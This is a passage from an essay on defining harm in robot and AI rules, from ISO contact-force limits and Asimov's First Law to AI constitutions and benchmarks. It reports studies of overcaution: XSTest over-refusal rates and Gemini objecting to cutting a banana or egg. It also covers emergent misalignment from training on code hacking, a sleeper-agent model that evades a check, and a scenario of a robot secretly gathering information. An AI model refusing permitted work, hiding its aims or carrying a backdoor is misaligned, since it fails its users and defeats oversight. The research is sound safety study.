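IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, explains that contact limits cover both pressure and force. Pressure limits matter most where a sharp edge on a tool or workpiece might touch someone, while force limits usually matter for broader contact, such as a bump from a padded robot arm. It also matters whether the person can move away. In "quasi-static" contact the robot clamps part of the body, typically a hand, and in "transient" contact it only pushes the person.

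The 2016 specification allows a force of up to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, on a clamped hand and up to 65 newtons on the face. Its pressure limits correspond to the point where people begin to feel pain.

These limits are now in ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, which was revised in 2025 to replace the 2011 edition. The Robot Report says the revision consolidates the separate specification, ISO/TS 15066, and *More safety for humans and machines*, from the industrial sensor maker SICK, says the specification has been completely incorporated. However, ISO's (2025) description of the new edition still lists ISO/TS 15066 as a complementary standard.

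A limit on contact force, stated in newtons, contains no moral words. An engineer can measure the force and compare it with the limit, and a machine can make the same check without assessing human welfare. This is a good answer to the claim that a robot can never apply a rule against harm without making moral judgements.

The committee that wrote the standard still had to make those ethical judgements for the robot. It decided that robots may touch workers, and that the start of pain was a better limit than a bruise or a broken bone. Hart described the general method, in which a legislature requires something vague, such as a "safe system" of work, and leaves a specialised body to determine what counts as safe in each industry.

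This precision comes with a narrow scope. ISO applied its 2016 specification only to industrial robots, though it noted that the principles might be useful elsewhere. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the part of the revised standard that deals with complete robot applications, excludes law enforcement, military, medical and personal healthcare uses. It also excludes situations where the public or non-working adults have access, and it doesn't cover noise, although noise can be a significant hazard. Most of Asimov's best-known robots would fall outside the standard, including Robbie in his nursery and Tony in Claire Belmont's house.

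Applying the limits to them would not help much. Herbie told his lies without touching anybody, and Easy needed only a pen to damage Ninheimer's reputation. The limits also have no equivalent of the inaction clause, so a robot could comply with them while letting a man beside it bleed to death. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how to weigh the harm of physical pain against the harm of architectural ugliness. Force limits don't address that question because they cover only what hurts the body.

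A fixed force limit can also give bad results in the cases it was meant to cover. Suppose a worker's arm is about to go into a press, and a robot can save him only by gripping his hand harder than the limit allows. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* warns that people who freeze the meaning of a rule in this way settle future cases "in the dark". The makers could add an exception for rescues, but they would then have to decide how much force a rescue justifies.

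Assigning numerical values to outcomes can cover more kinds of harm, but someone has to choose the values. In Hibbard's example, an AI police officer sees a hitman aiming a gun at a victim. Each man may be left dead, wounded or unhurt, which makes nine possible outcomes. Hibbard gives each outcome a value, from 0 if both men die to 1 if neither is shot. When these values are weighted by probability, shooting at the hitman scores 0.764 and holding fire scores 0.36, so the officer shoots.

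Hibbard regards such values as a way to resolve the ambiguities of Asimov's laws, and they do produce a definite answer. But his figures make the victim's survival count four times as much as the hitman's. The same probabilities give a different result if the two lives count equally:

| Weight on the two men's survival | Value of shooting | Value of holding fire | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
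| Victim 80%, hitman 20% (Hibbard's figures) | 0.76 | 0.36 | Shoots |
| Victim 50%, hitman 50% | 0.55 | 0.60 | Holds fire |

Most people would probably favour the victim, but the First Law doesn't. Clarke observes that it gives a robot no way to tell a good person from a bad one, and that it might even require a robot to restrain someone defending himself, to protect his attacker. The decision to shoot therefore depends on the weights chosen by whoever drew up the table. Hibbard doesn't think people could complete such a table for everything they care about. He argues that no set of rules adequately describes human values and that AI systems should learn those values statistically.

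### "Reasonable care" and "do no harm"

Law and medicine rely on moral words that nobody has defined precisely. The law of negligence requires people to take "reasonable care" to avoid injuring others. An ancient Greek medical text tells physicians to help, or at least to do no harm. Few people think these rules are meaningless, so it may seem unfair to demand that Asimov define harm.

The comparison shows that a rule can be useful without containing its own ethics, but judges and doctors still rely on ethics they get from elsewhere. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* describes how this works for reasonable care. The aim is to prevent substantial harm without sacrificing too much else. Stopping to look before crossing a road is normally a small sacrifice, but it is a larger one when a passenger is bleeding to death on the way to hospital. Individuals have to strike the balance themselves, and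 a court may decide afterwards that they got it wrong. If later courts follow that decision, the standard becomes a little more definite.

Doctors learn what "do no harm" requires through years of supervised practice, which is how a surgeon can cut people open every day without feeling that she is violating the maxim. The words alone decide very little, since American doctors cared about their patients both in 1961, when they hid most cancer diagnoses, and in 1979, when they disclosed nearly all of them.

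Robots could have some equivalent of this training. Asimov's robots learn from experience, and Nestor 10 learned a good deal from the technicians around him. But they have no equivalent of a court. Kallner's staff ruled, in effect, that half an hour in the gamma field did a man no harm. In a legal system, that ruling would bind even those who disagreed with it, but at Hyper Base each robot's own view of harm took precedence over the staff's.

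U.S. Robots could have changed this by building robots that accepted some outside body's decisions about what harm means. The body could rule on types of case in advance, so a robot in an emergency wouldn't have to wait for a hearing. It might decide that half an hour in a moderate field was harmless but a man who had collapsed there needed help. Its rulings would serve as precedents.

Precedents would reduce the number of doubtful cases, but robots would still meet new ones. A ruling about gamma rays doesn't settle what to do about a technician on an unsteady ladder. Hart points out that someone who reasons from a plain case to a doubtful one must decide whether the two are alike enough in the relevant respects. Rules for interpreting the rules don't remove the difficulty, because they too contain general words that need interpreting. The robot would still have to make moral judgements,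 though people could correct its mistakes before the next case.

Whoever controlled the rulings would also have great power over the robots, because a corrupt ruling on "harm" would get around the First Law as effectively as the narrow definitions of "human" that Clarke describes. Courts offer some protection against this by hearing both sides and giving reasons in public, safeguards that would be missing if a manufacturer quietly sent its robots a new definition.

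Moral standards also change, and courts can overrule old decisions. Clarke doubts that people could update robots so easily, because most of a robot's values would be implicit and scattered throughout the system, so engineers couldn't just replace one part. He recommended in 1994 that people keep for themselves any decision they couldn't reduce to a definite procedure. One of his reasons was that trained people might make fewer serious mistakes, which is less convincing now that computers do well at many tasks of this kind. His other reason was that people may prefer to suffer from the mistakes of a fellow human being, which they can understand, and this doesn't depend on how well computers perform.

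### What the stories prove about rules

Clarke concludes that Asimov's stories, taken together, refute the idea Asimov started with, because they show that nobody can reliably control robots by devising and applying a set of rules. The best evidence for this reading is that many of the robots who cause trouble are obeying the laws. Herbie, for example, became telepathic through an unexplained manufacturing fault, but he lied because he was following the First Law.

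Clarke does not expect more rules to solve the problem either. He tried to write down the extra laws that the stories take for granted. One forbids a robot to act unless the Laws of Robotics govern its actions, and another forbids it to help build a robot that is exempt from them. Each addition made the system more complicated and created new problems. He predicted that a real set of laws would have to draw on human morality as well as engineering, and that the politics of writing it would probably produce "fuzzy generalities" that nobody could program.

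A weakness of this reading is that fiction is a biased sample. Hart accused some American legal scholars of exaggerating the uncertainty of law because they concentrated on difficult appeals. One of them, Karl Llewellyn, knew the danger well. In a passage that Schauer quotes, he wrote that litigated cases bear the same relation to ordinary disputes as does "homicidal mania or sleeping sickness, to our normal life". Asimov's stories are even less typical, because a robot that works without incident doesn't make much of a plot. He wrote about Herbie rather than the thirty-three robots of the same model that caused no trouble.

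Clarke could reply that a safety rule has to work in rare cases too, and that one robot like Herbie is enough to make the First Law unreliable. That is fair, but the stories can't establish how rare such failures would be, because Asimov decided what happened in them. They show that a robot could follow a sensible-looking rule, interpret it plausibly and still do something terrible. Clarke's conclusion about all possible rules needs more support, since a limit on contact force is also a rule and can control one narrow kind of behaviour quite well.

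James Gunn, the science-fiction scholar, treated the stories more as a literary exercise. In 1982 he suggested that they were best analysed through the ambiguity of the laws, which Asimov had used for "twenty-nine variations upon a theme". This explains some inconsistencies that are awkward for Clarke. Herbie can't bear to embarrass two scientists, whereas the Brain in "Escape!" lets two engineers experience their own deaths and plays jokes on them. If the stories are puzzles, each definition of harm has to work only within its own story, though an engineer would want to know which robot's definition was correct.

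Gunn's reading is a useful warning against treating the stories as test results, but it is compatible with the argument about harm. Asimov could get so many variations out of the First Law partly because it left the meaning of "harm" open. The American computer scientist Cal Newport, writing in 2025, also finds unusual cases and ambiguities at the centre of almost every plot in *I, Robot*. He draws the practical lesson that humanlike behaviour is easier to program than humanlike ethics.

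Asimov continued to defend the laws, arguing in a 1981 essay that they apply to every tool people use. A tool should be safe, it should do its job unless that would endanger the user, and it should stay intact unless its use or somebody's safety requires its destruction. He called the laws the only way for rational people to deal with robots "or with anything else", but added sadly that human beings are not always rational.

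This is hard to dispute as advice to designers. A company that makes electric drills can put safety first without a theory of harm, because it knows from long experience of accidents which injuries to guard against. But the company interprets the word "safe" before the drill leaves the factory, much as a standards committee does when it limits the force of a robot's arm. Herbie's makers can't do this for him, because he has to decide in the middle of a conversation whether the truth will harm the person who asked for it.

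"Evidence" (1946) contains a more ambitious defence. Stephen Byerley is running for office when an opponent accuses him of being a robot. Calvin explains that Byerley's good behaviour can't settle the matter, because the Three Laws match the principles of many of the world's ethical systems. Decent people also avoid harming others, respect proper authority and look after themselves. If Byerley follows the laws, he may be a robot or "a very good man". But a very good man must already know a good deal about what hurts people, and which hurts matter, before he can follow a rule against harm well, and he doesn't learn this from the rule.

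## How rules for present AI systems spell out harm

For a long time, engineers had no way to give a machine the knowledge of people needed to follow a rule against harm. In 2009 roboticists said they couldn't build Asimov's laws into robots because the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, quote this remark and point out that the situation has changed. A developer can now write a rule in plain English and put it in a language model's instructions. The model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, so it can use the word "harm" much as people do.

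In AI, a constitution is a written set of principles that developers use to train or steer a system. Some constitutions repeat Asimov's laws and leave "harm" as vague as he did. Others list kinds of harm, contain detailed rules built up from examples, or give the model factors to weigh.

### Asimov's laws as instructions

*TrustAgent* (Hua, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a slightly reworded version of Asimov's laws as the general part of a constitution for AI agents, which are language models that plan a task and use outside tools to carry it out. Its First Law forbids a robot to "cause harm", where Asimov's forbids it to "injure", so the new version uses the term "harm" throughout. The constitution also includes Asimov's later law about harm to humanity.

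The researchers considered these laws too abstract to direct an agent in a specific situation. They also thought "harm" and "humanity" were open to "a wide range of interpretations", which could make agents behave unpredictably. They therefore added detailed rules for housekeeping, finance, medicine, food and chemistry. For example, an agent handling money must not overdraw the account, and one running a chemistry experiment must never return unused chemicals to their original container. These rules require much less interpretation than a ban on harm.

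At each step of a plan, the system looked up the five most relevant rules, and GPT-4 inspected the proposed action for violations. On 70 simulated tasks, the average safety score rose for all five models tested. GPT-4, the safest of them, went from 2.15 to 2.56 out of 3. But GPT-4 also did the scoring, so the checks and the scores probably relied on much the same standard of danger. The experiments also didn't test Asimov's laws separately from the detailed rules, so the laws may have contributed nothing.

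Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, used the Three Laws word for word and without any detailed rules. The paper deals with a problem called emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Kolář trained a small model to hack code and added a check on its answers:

1. The model answers a question.
2. A frozen copy of the model receives the answer along with the Three Laws, and labels it "ethical", "neutral" or "non-ethical".
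3. If the answer breaks a law, the model writes a replacement that complies with all three. The instructions specify that the replacement must not be a refusal.
4. Training makes the replacement more likely and the original answer less likely, while the training in hacking continues.

Training minimises a total error, *L = L(task) + 0.1 × L(ethics)*. The small weight on the second term keeps the ethical correction from interfering with the task.

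A larger model then scored the small model's answers to 24 harmless questions. Over five runs, the average was 91 with the check and 85 without it. Kolář found that the larger model gave 85 or 90 to answers that didn't match its own judgments, even when a person would have seen nothing wrong with them, so some of this modest gain may reflect the larger model's preferences rather than the quality of the answers.

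Kolář also tried replacing the Three Laws in the check. One version added the law about humanity, another asked whether the answer fitted the teachings of Jesus, and a third asked whether a reasonable, law-abiding person would give it. The choice made a "negligible" difference, which suggests that the First Law's wording mattered little and that the results depended on what the model had already learned about bad behaviour. The test may also have been too easy to reveal differences between the versions, since a blatantly vicious answer would fail all four standards. Hart's park rule would look equally clear if it were tested only on cars. Kolář expects the method to fail where people couldn't state a rule for telling right from wrong.

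### Rules that mention distress

A constitution can also spell out harm in more detail. For *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had Google's Gemini model recall decisions made by robots and computers in 824 science fiction films, television series and books, then write rules that would have prevented the bad ones. This gave them more than 13,000 rules, which they combined into constitutions of various lengths.

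Gemini also revised the rules, listing the ethical problems with a rule, rewriting it to deal with them, and repeating the process up to ten times. One rule, inspired by *R.U.R.*, forbade a robot to start violence against humans "unless in immediate self-defense". By the fifth revision, the rule forbade self-defense that posed "any risk of harm to a human". That closes a loophole, but "any risk" is the standard that caused so much trouble at Hyper Base. It could prevent a robot from pulling its arm free of a machine because it might bump into someone.

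Some of these constitutions explicitly cover psychological harm. Gemini's explanations of one set of 128 revised rules cite a ban on "physical harm, significant emotional distress" and on actions that risk severe long-term harm. Under another constitution, which Sermanet and colleagues generated from photographs, a robot must avoid causing "harm, distress, or confusion".

Herbie followed a rule much like the second one. It sets no minimum for distress, so it covers Lanning's embarrassment as well as Calvin's heartbreak. The word "significant" in the first rule would help him in the final scene, since two scientists' wounded pride probably doesn't qualify. It would help less with Calvin, whose misery was serious. Gemini also read that constitution as requiring honesty, so a robot that followed it would have a reason to comfort her with a lie and a reason not to, and would still have to decide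 which rule mattered more.

The researchers tested the constitutions on 51 questions based on six works, including "Runaround". Each question described a predicament and offered several possible actions, 264 in all. Three people judged whether each action was desirable, and the main scores cover the 189 on which they all agreed. The robots' and computers' decisions in the original fiction matched these judgements only 21.2% of the time. Gemini matched them 79.4% of the time without a constitution, 91.0% with Asimov's Three Laws, and 95.8% with the Three Laws after one automatic revision.

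*SciFi-Benchmark* also reports a harsher test, in which the researchers told Gemini to treat good as bad and bad as good while still strictly obeying its constitution. The score for the revised Three Laws fell to 45.0%, slightly worse than guessing. A set of 128 rules that Gemini had revised ten times scored 92.3% on this test and 91.5% on the ordinary one. The paper's summary quotes 95.8% and 92.3% together, so readers could think that one constitution achieved both.

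The comparison with no constitution is also not quite fair, because without one Gemini had to judge whether an action was desirable. The researchers consider that harder than judging whether an action broke the rules, which was Gemini's task when it had a constitution.

### Rules generated from photographs

Science fiction is an odd place to learn about household accidents. Sermanet and colleagues started instead from ordinary photographs of homes and offices, taken from cameras on robots and people. They turned each photograph into rules as follows:

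1. A model that can interpret images suggests a change that would make the scene more dangerous, such as adding a chainsaw to a table.
2. An image generator produces the altered picture.
3. The first model imagines several situations for the picture and writes good, bad and neutral instructions for each. Cutting a table leg with the chainsaw might suit a demolition robot, but not a butler clearing the table.
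4. It also writes rules that would prevent the bad instructions. One of them was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
5. The system merges thousands of such rules into a constitution, discarding most of the duplicates, and may then revise it by inventing cases in which a rule gives the wrong result.

When the researchers applied this last step to the First Law, it produced the familiar case of a robot surgeon that refuses to operate. The revised law required the robot to minimise harm instead.

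The test included questions about pictures, ethical dilemmas, and questions based on injuries that American hospitals had reported. In one of these, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline, and the instruction is to forget to use the guard. As in the science-fiction study, the researchers compared Gemini's verdicts with people's, using both ordinary prompts and prompts that reversed good and bad.

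| Constitution | Length in characters | Match with people, ordinary prompt | Match with people, reversed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Three Laws, revised ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| 128 rules from photographs, revised ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The revised version of Asimov's laws scored worse than the original on both tests. Telling a robot to minimise harm is sensible, but it gives the model more to interpret, which may be why the scores fell.

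The three-word constitution "Do no harm" scored 86.3% with the ordinary prompt, better than the Three Laws and only 1.4 points below nearly 300,000 characters of detailed rules. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that this score reflects the model more than the constitution, since three words contain so little information. The medical version of the maxim similarly relies on what doctors already know.

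The same words can also have different effects on different models. On the injury questions, adding the Three Laws lowered Gemini's score from 89.7% to 87.6% but raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 92.0%. These differences are small and may be due to a few answers, but they are not evidence that the text of the First Law determines what counts as harm.

### Factors to weigh, and white lies

Companies that sell AI assistants also write rules about harm, and these have to cover almost anything a user might ask. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, in the version published in January 2026, relies mostly on judgement. It lists factors for the model to consider rather than formally defining harm, including how likely, severe and reversible the harm would be, how many people it would affect, and whether those at risk have consented. Other factors are how much the model's help adds to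 what is freely available and how directly it would contribute to the harm.

These factors fill several of the gaps in the First Law. Considering severity and likelihood lets the model ignore remote dangers, which the robots at Hyper Base could not do. The document would have the model weigh the two together, refusing some requests even if only one user in a million could use the answer to do something terrible, and granting others even if most users meant harm, because the answers could do little damage. Adults may consent to lawful risks to their own safety. A few prohibitions, such as the one on helping to create biological weapons, are absolute.

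Anthropic also wants the model to take special responsibility for harm it causes, and puts many limits on intervening to prevent harm that nobody has asked it to address. This is closer to the weakened First Law than to the original. An assistant that intervened whenever it suspected danger would presumably interfere with people even more than the robots at Hyper Base did.

The same document rules out white lies, even the kind many people tell about a disappointing gift. The model may choose what to emphasise and put things kindly, but it may not deceive. Its duty to share information is weaker, and other considerations can outweigh it. Under these rules, Herbie could not have told Calvin that Ashe loved her. He could have kept quiet, as she had asked him to, or sympathised without saying anything false. Most people in Levine's studies would allow more lies than this, at least when the truth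 would hurt and do no good.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, relies more on categories of content to address harm. Under the 2025 versions, models should not give detailed, actionable steps for activities that could harm people or property, but they may give more general information on many of the same subjects. By default, a model must not mislead users, either with false statements or by withholding information that would materially change their understanding. A robot that said nothing when Bogert asked about the resignation, and let him go on hoping, might have broken this rule.

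Neither company assigns numerical weights to its factors, so a model still has to weigh a small chance of serious harm against a large chance of being useful. Herbie would similarly have had to assign weights to two scientists' pride under the rules in *The Robots of Dawn*.

### Bananas, eggs and doing nothing

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it looks harmful. Röttger and colleagues built an early test for it, *XSTest* (2023), from 250 safe questions that contain alarming words, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process, which is a running computer program. Meta's Llama 2, with its original instructions, fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 22%. Meta has long since replaced that model, so the figures don't describe current assistants, but they show how badly caution can go wrong.

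Sermanet and colleagues found the same problem in a live demonstration. They connected Gemini to a video call, gave it a generated constitution, and asked whether various actions were allowed. It correctly allowed someone to cut a banana with a knife and objected to using the knife on a hand. On another occasion it objected to cutting the banana, because rule 35 required it to protect fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg, which it classed as a living thing. One generated rule prohibited robots from touching door handles without adult supervision.

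The researchers point out that a hospital might want the rule about door handles, and that some people do think eating eggs is wrong. The banana case is simply a mistake. A banana is fragile in a sense, but a rule about fragile things exists to protect what somebody wants to keep whole. Fuller's truck on its pedestal raised the same difficulty, which can arise more often with a longer list of rules.

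Safety rules can also make an agent less helpful without making it refuse outright. Hua and colleagues conclude that their safeguards did not reduce helpfulness, and average helpfulness did rise for every model, but some models became less helpful on certain kinds of tasks. On housekeeping tasks, GPT-4's safety score rose from 1.80 to 2.57 while its helpfulness fell from 1.90 to 1.24. On financial tasks, helpfulness fell for four of the five models, though only very slightly for GPT-4.

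*SciFi-Benchmark* analyzes one constitution's twelve mistakes, including a stranger kind in which Gemini objected to an AI's inaction. In one question, an AI that has concluded it must take control of the world can instead go on studying human values without acting. All three people thought this was fine, but Gemini decided that it broke the rules because delay would fail to prevent possible harm. In another question, Gemini objected when an AI left society as it was, because the AI was passing up a chance to improve people's lives.

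Here a broad duty to prevent harm discourages the model from holding back. Calvin used the same reasoning against Herbie when she made him agree that silence would hurt Lanning and Bogert. An AI that thinks it wrong to leave people alone could do far more damage than a chatbot that annoys users by refusing to discuss computer processes.

Gemini also made the opposite mistake of missing problems. In one case, a factory robot plans for peaceful coexistence with humans while secretly gathering information. Gemini reported no violation because the aim was to reduce harm, but all three people found the behavior undesirable, probably because of the secrecy. Gemini did flag deception in a question based on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so it was inconsistent about deception. Herbie also gave no sign of counting deception itself as a harm.

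### When people disagree about the answers

All these scores treat people's judgements as the correct answers. That works only if people agree, and in the science-fiction test the three raters were unanimous on 71.5% of the possible actions. They disagreed, for example, over whether a rubbish-collecting robot should crush a plant sprout as its instructions required, and whether a military computer that had become conscious should shut itself down in case it was a threat. The researchers left answers on which the raters disagreed out of the main scores, along with a few that the raters had flagged as faulty.

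They acknowledge that this probably favours easier answers, and they report separate results that include the majority verdicts. But the headline score of 95.8% measures Gemini's agreement with people only on cases where people agreed with one another. Hart would have called most of these cases the core of the rule, and the difficult part of defining harm lies outside it.

Majority voting gets more answers into the test, but the majority of three raters can easily differ from the majority of the population. Suppose 60% of the population thinks an action is harmful, and a researcher picks three people at random. The chance that at least two of them call it harmful is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. The other 35% or so of the time, the test would record the minority's opinion as the right answer and mark a model wrong for giving the majority's.

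More raters would solve that problem but not the underlying one. Even if 60% of people in a large survey object to something, that doesn't prove the other 40% wrong. A larger survey also wouldn't settle whom to ask. Sermanet and colleagues recommend that each group vote on rules for its own setting, with a shared set of rules for matters on which nearly everyone agrees. That seems reasonable for door handles but is harder to apply to a comforting lie to a patient, because American doctors and the American public disagreed about such lies for years.

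### Whether a learned concept of harm is enough

According to the argument about undefined rules, a robot can't apply the First Law well unless it gets its ethics from somewhere else. Present language models pick up a concept of harm from the writing they learn from and from people's ratings of their answers, and they can apply it to cases that no rule-maker foresaw. Even if McDowell was right about evaluative words, these models have at least learned to imitate people who understand the point of those words. That is an advance on the engineering Clarke had in mind in 1993, when a designer would have had to write the concept down.

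"Do no harm" worked because Gemini already had a good idea of what people consider harmful. When the researchers told it to reverse good and bad, its agreement with people under the Three Laws fell by 20 points, although the text of the laws stayed the same. Under the long constitution, agreement fell by only about seven points, presumably because many of the constitution's rules need little moral judgement. The researchers' example is a rule against leaving a fenced area, which means the same thing to a wicked robot as to a good one. The evidence is imperfect, since the reversed prompt is an odd instruction that may simply have confused the model, but it fits with Kolář's finding that quite different moral standards had nearly the same effect.

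A concept that a model has learned is also hard to inspect. A trained model contains no definition of harm that a manager at U.S. Robots could read and object to. Sermanet and colleagues partly address this by having the model name the rule it is applying, give its reason and suggest a safer alternative. That made the mistake about the banana easy to spot. But the explanation is also generated by the model, and it may not describe how the model reached its verdict.

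Writing everything out as rules is meant to let people inspect the standard, which works when the constitution is short. But the best-scoring constitution is roughly 50,000 words long, and hardly anyone would check it line by line.

People also contributed less to these constitutions than readers might assume. In the science-fiction study, Gemini supplied the stories from its training, wrote the questions and answers, proposed the rules, removed those it classified as unethical, revised the rest and applied them. The three raters only marked the results. The constitution's idea of harm therefore comes largely from Gemini's training, which drew on an enormous number of writers and raters whom nobody consulted about robots. A company can change that idea by training the model on different examples, without changing the rules.

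Kolář argues that if the original model is ethical, a stronger model that learns from its judgements will be ethical too. By the same reasoning, the stronger model will also inherit the original's blind spots. A model that doesn't count secrecy as harmful will approve its own secretive answers, and training won't correct them. Kolář's method failed in a related way on a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until something triggers its bad behaviour. The check found nothing wrong until the bad behaviour had begun.

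People can find such gaps by testing, but only where they think to look. Many of Sermanet and colleagues' questions are based on hospital reports, which record burns, cuts and poisonings because these bring people to an emergency department. Herbie would have done well on questions like these, because he understood physical dangers such as slicing carrots without a guard.
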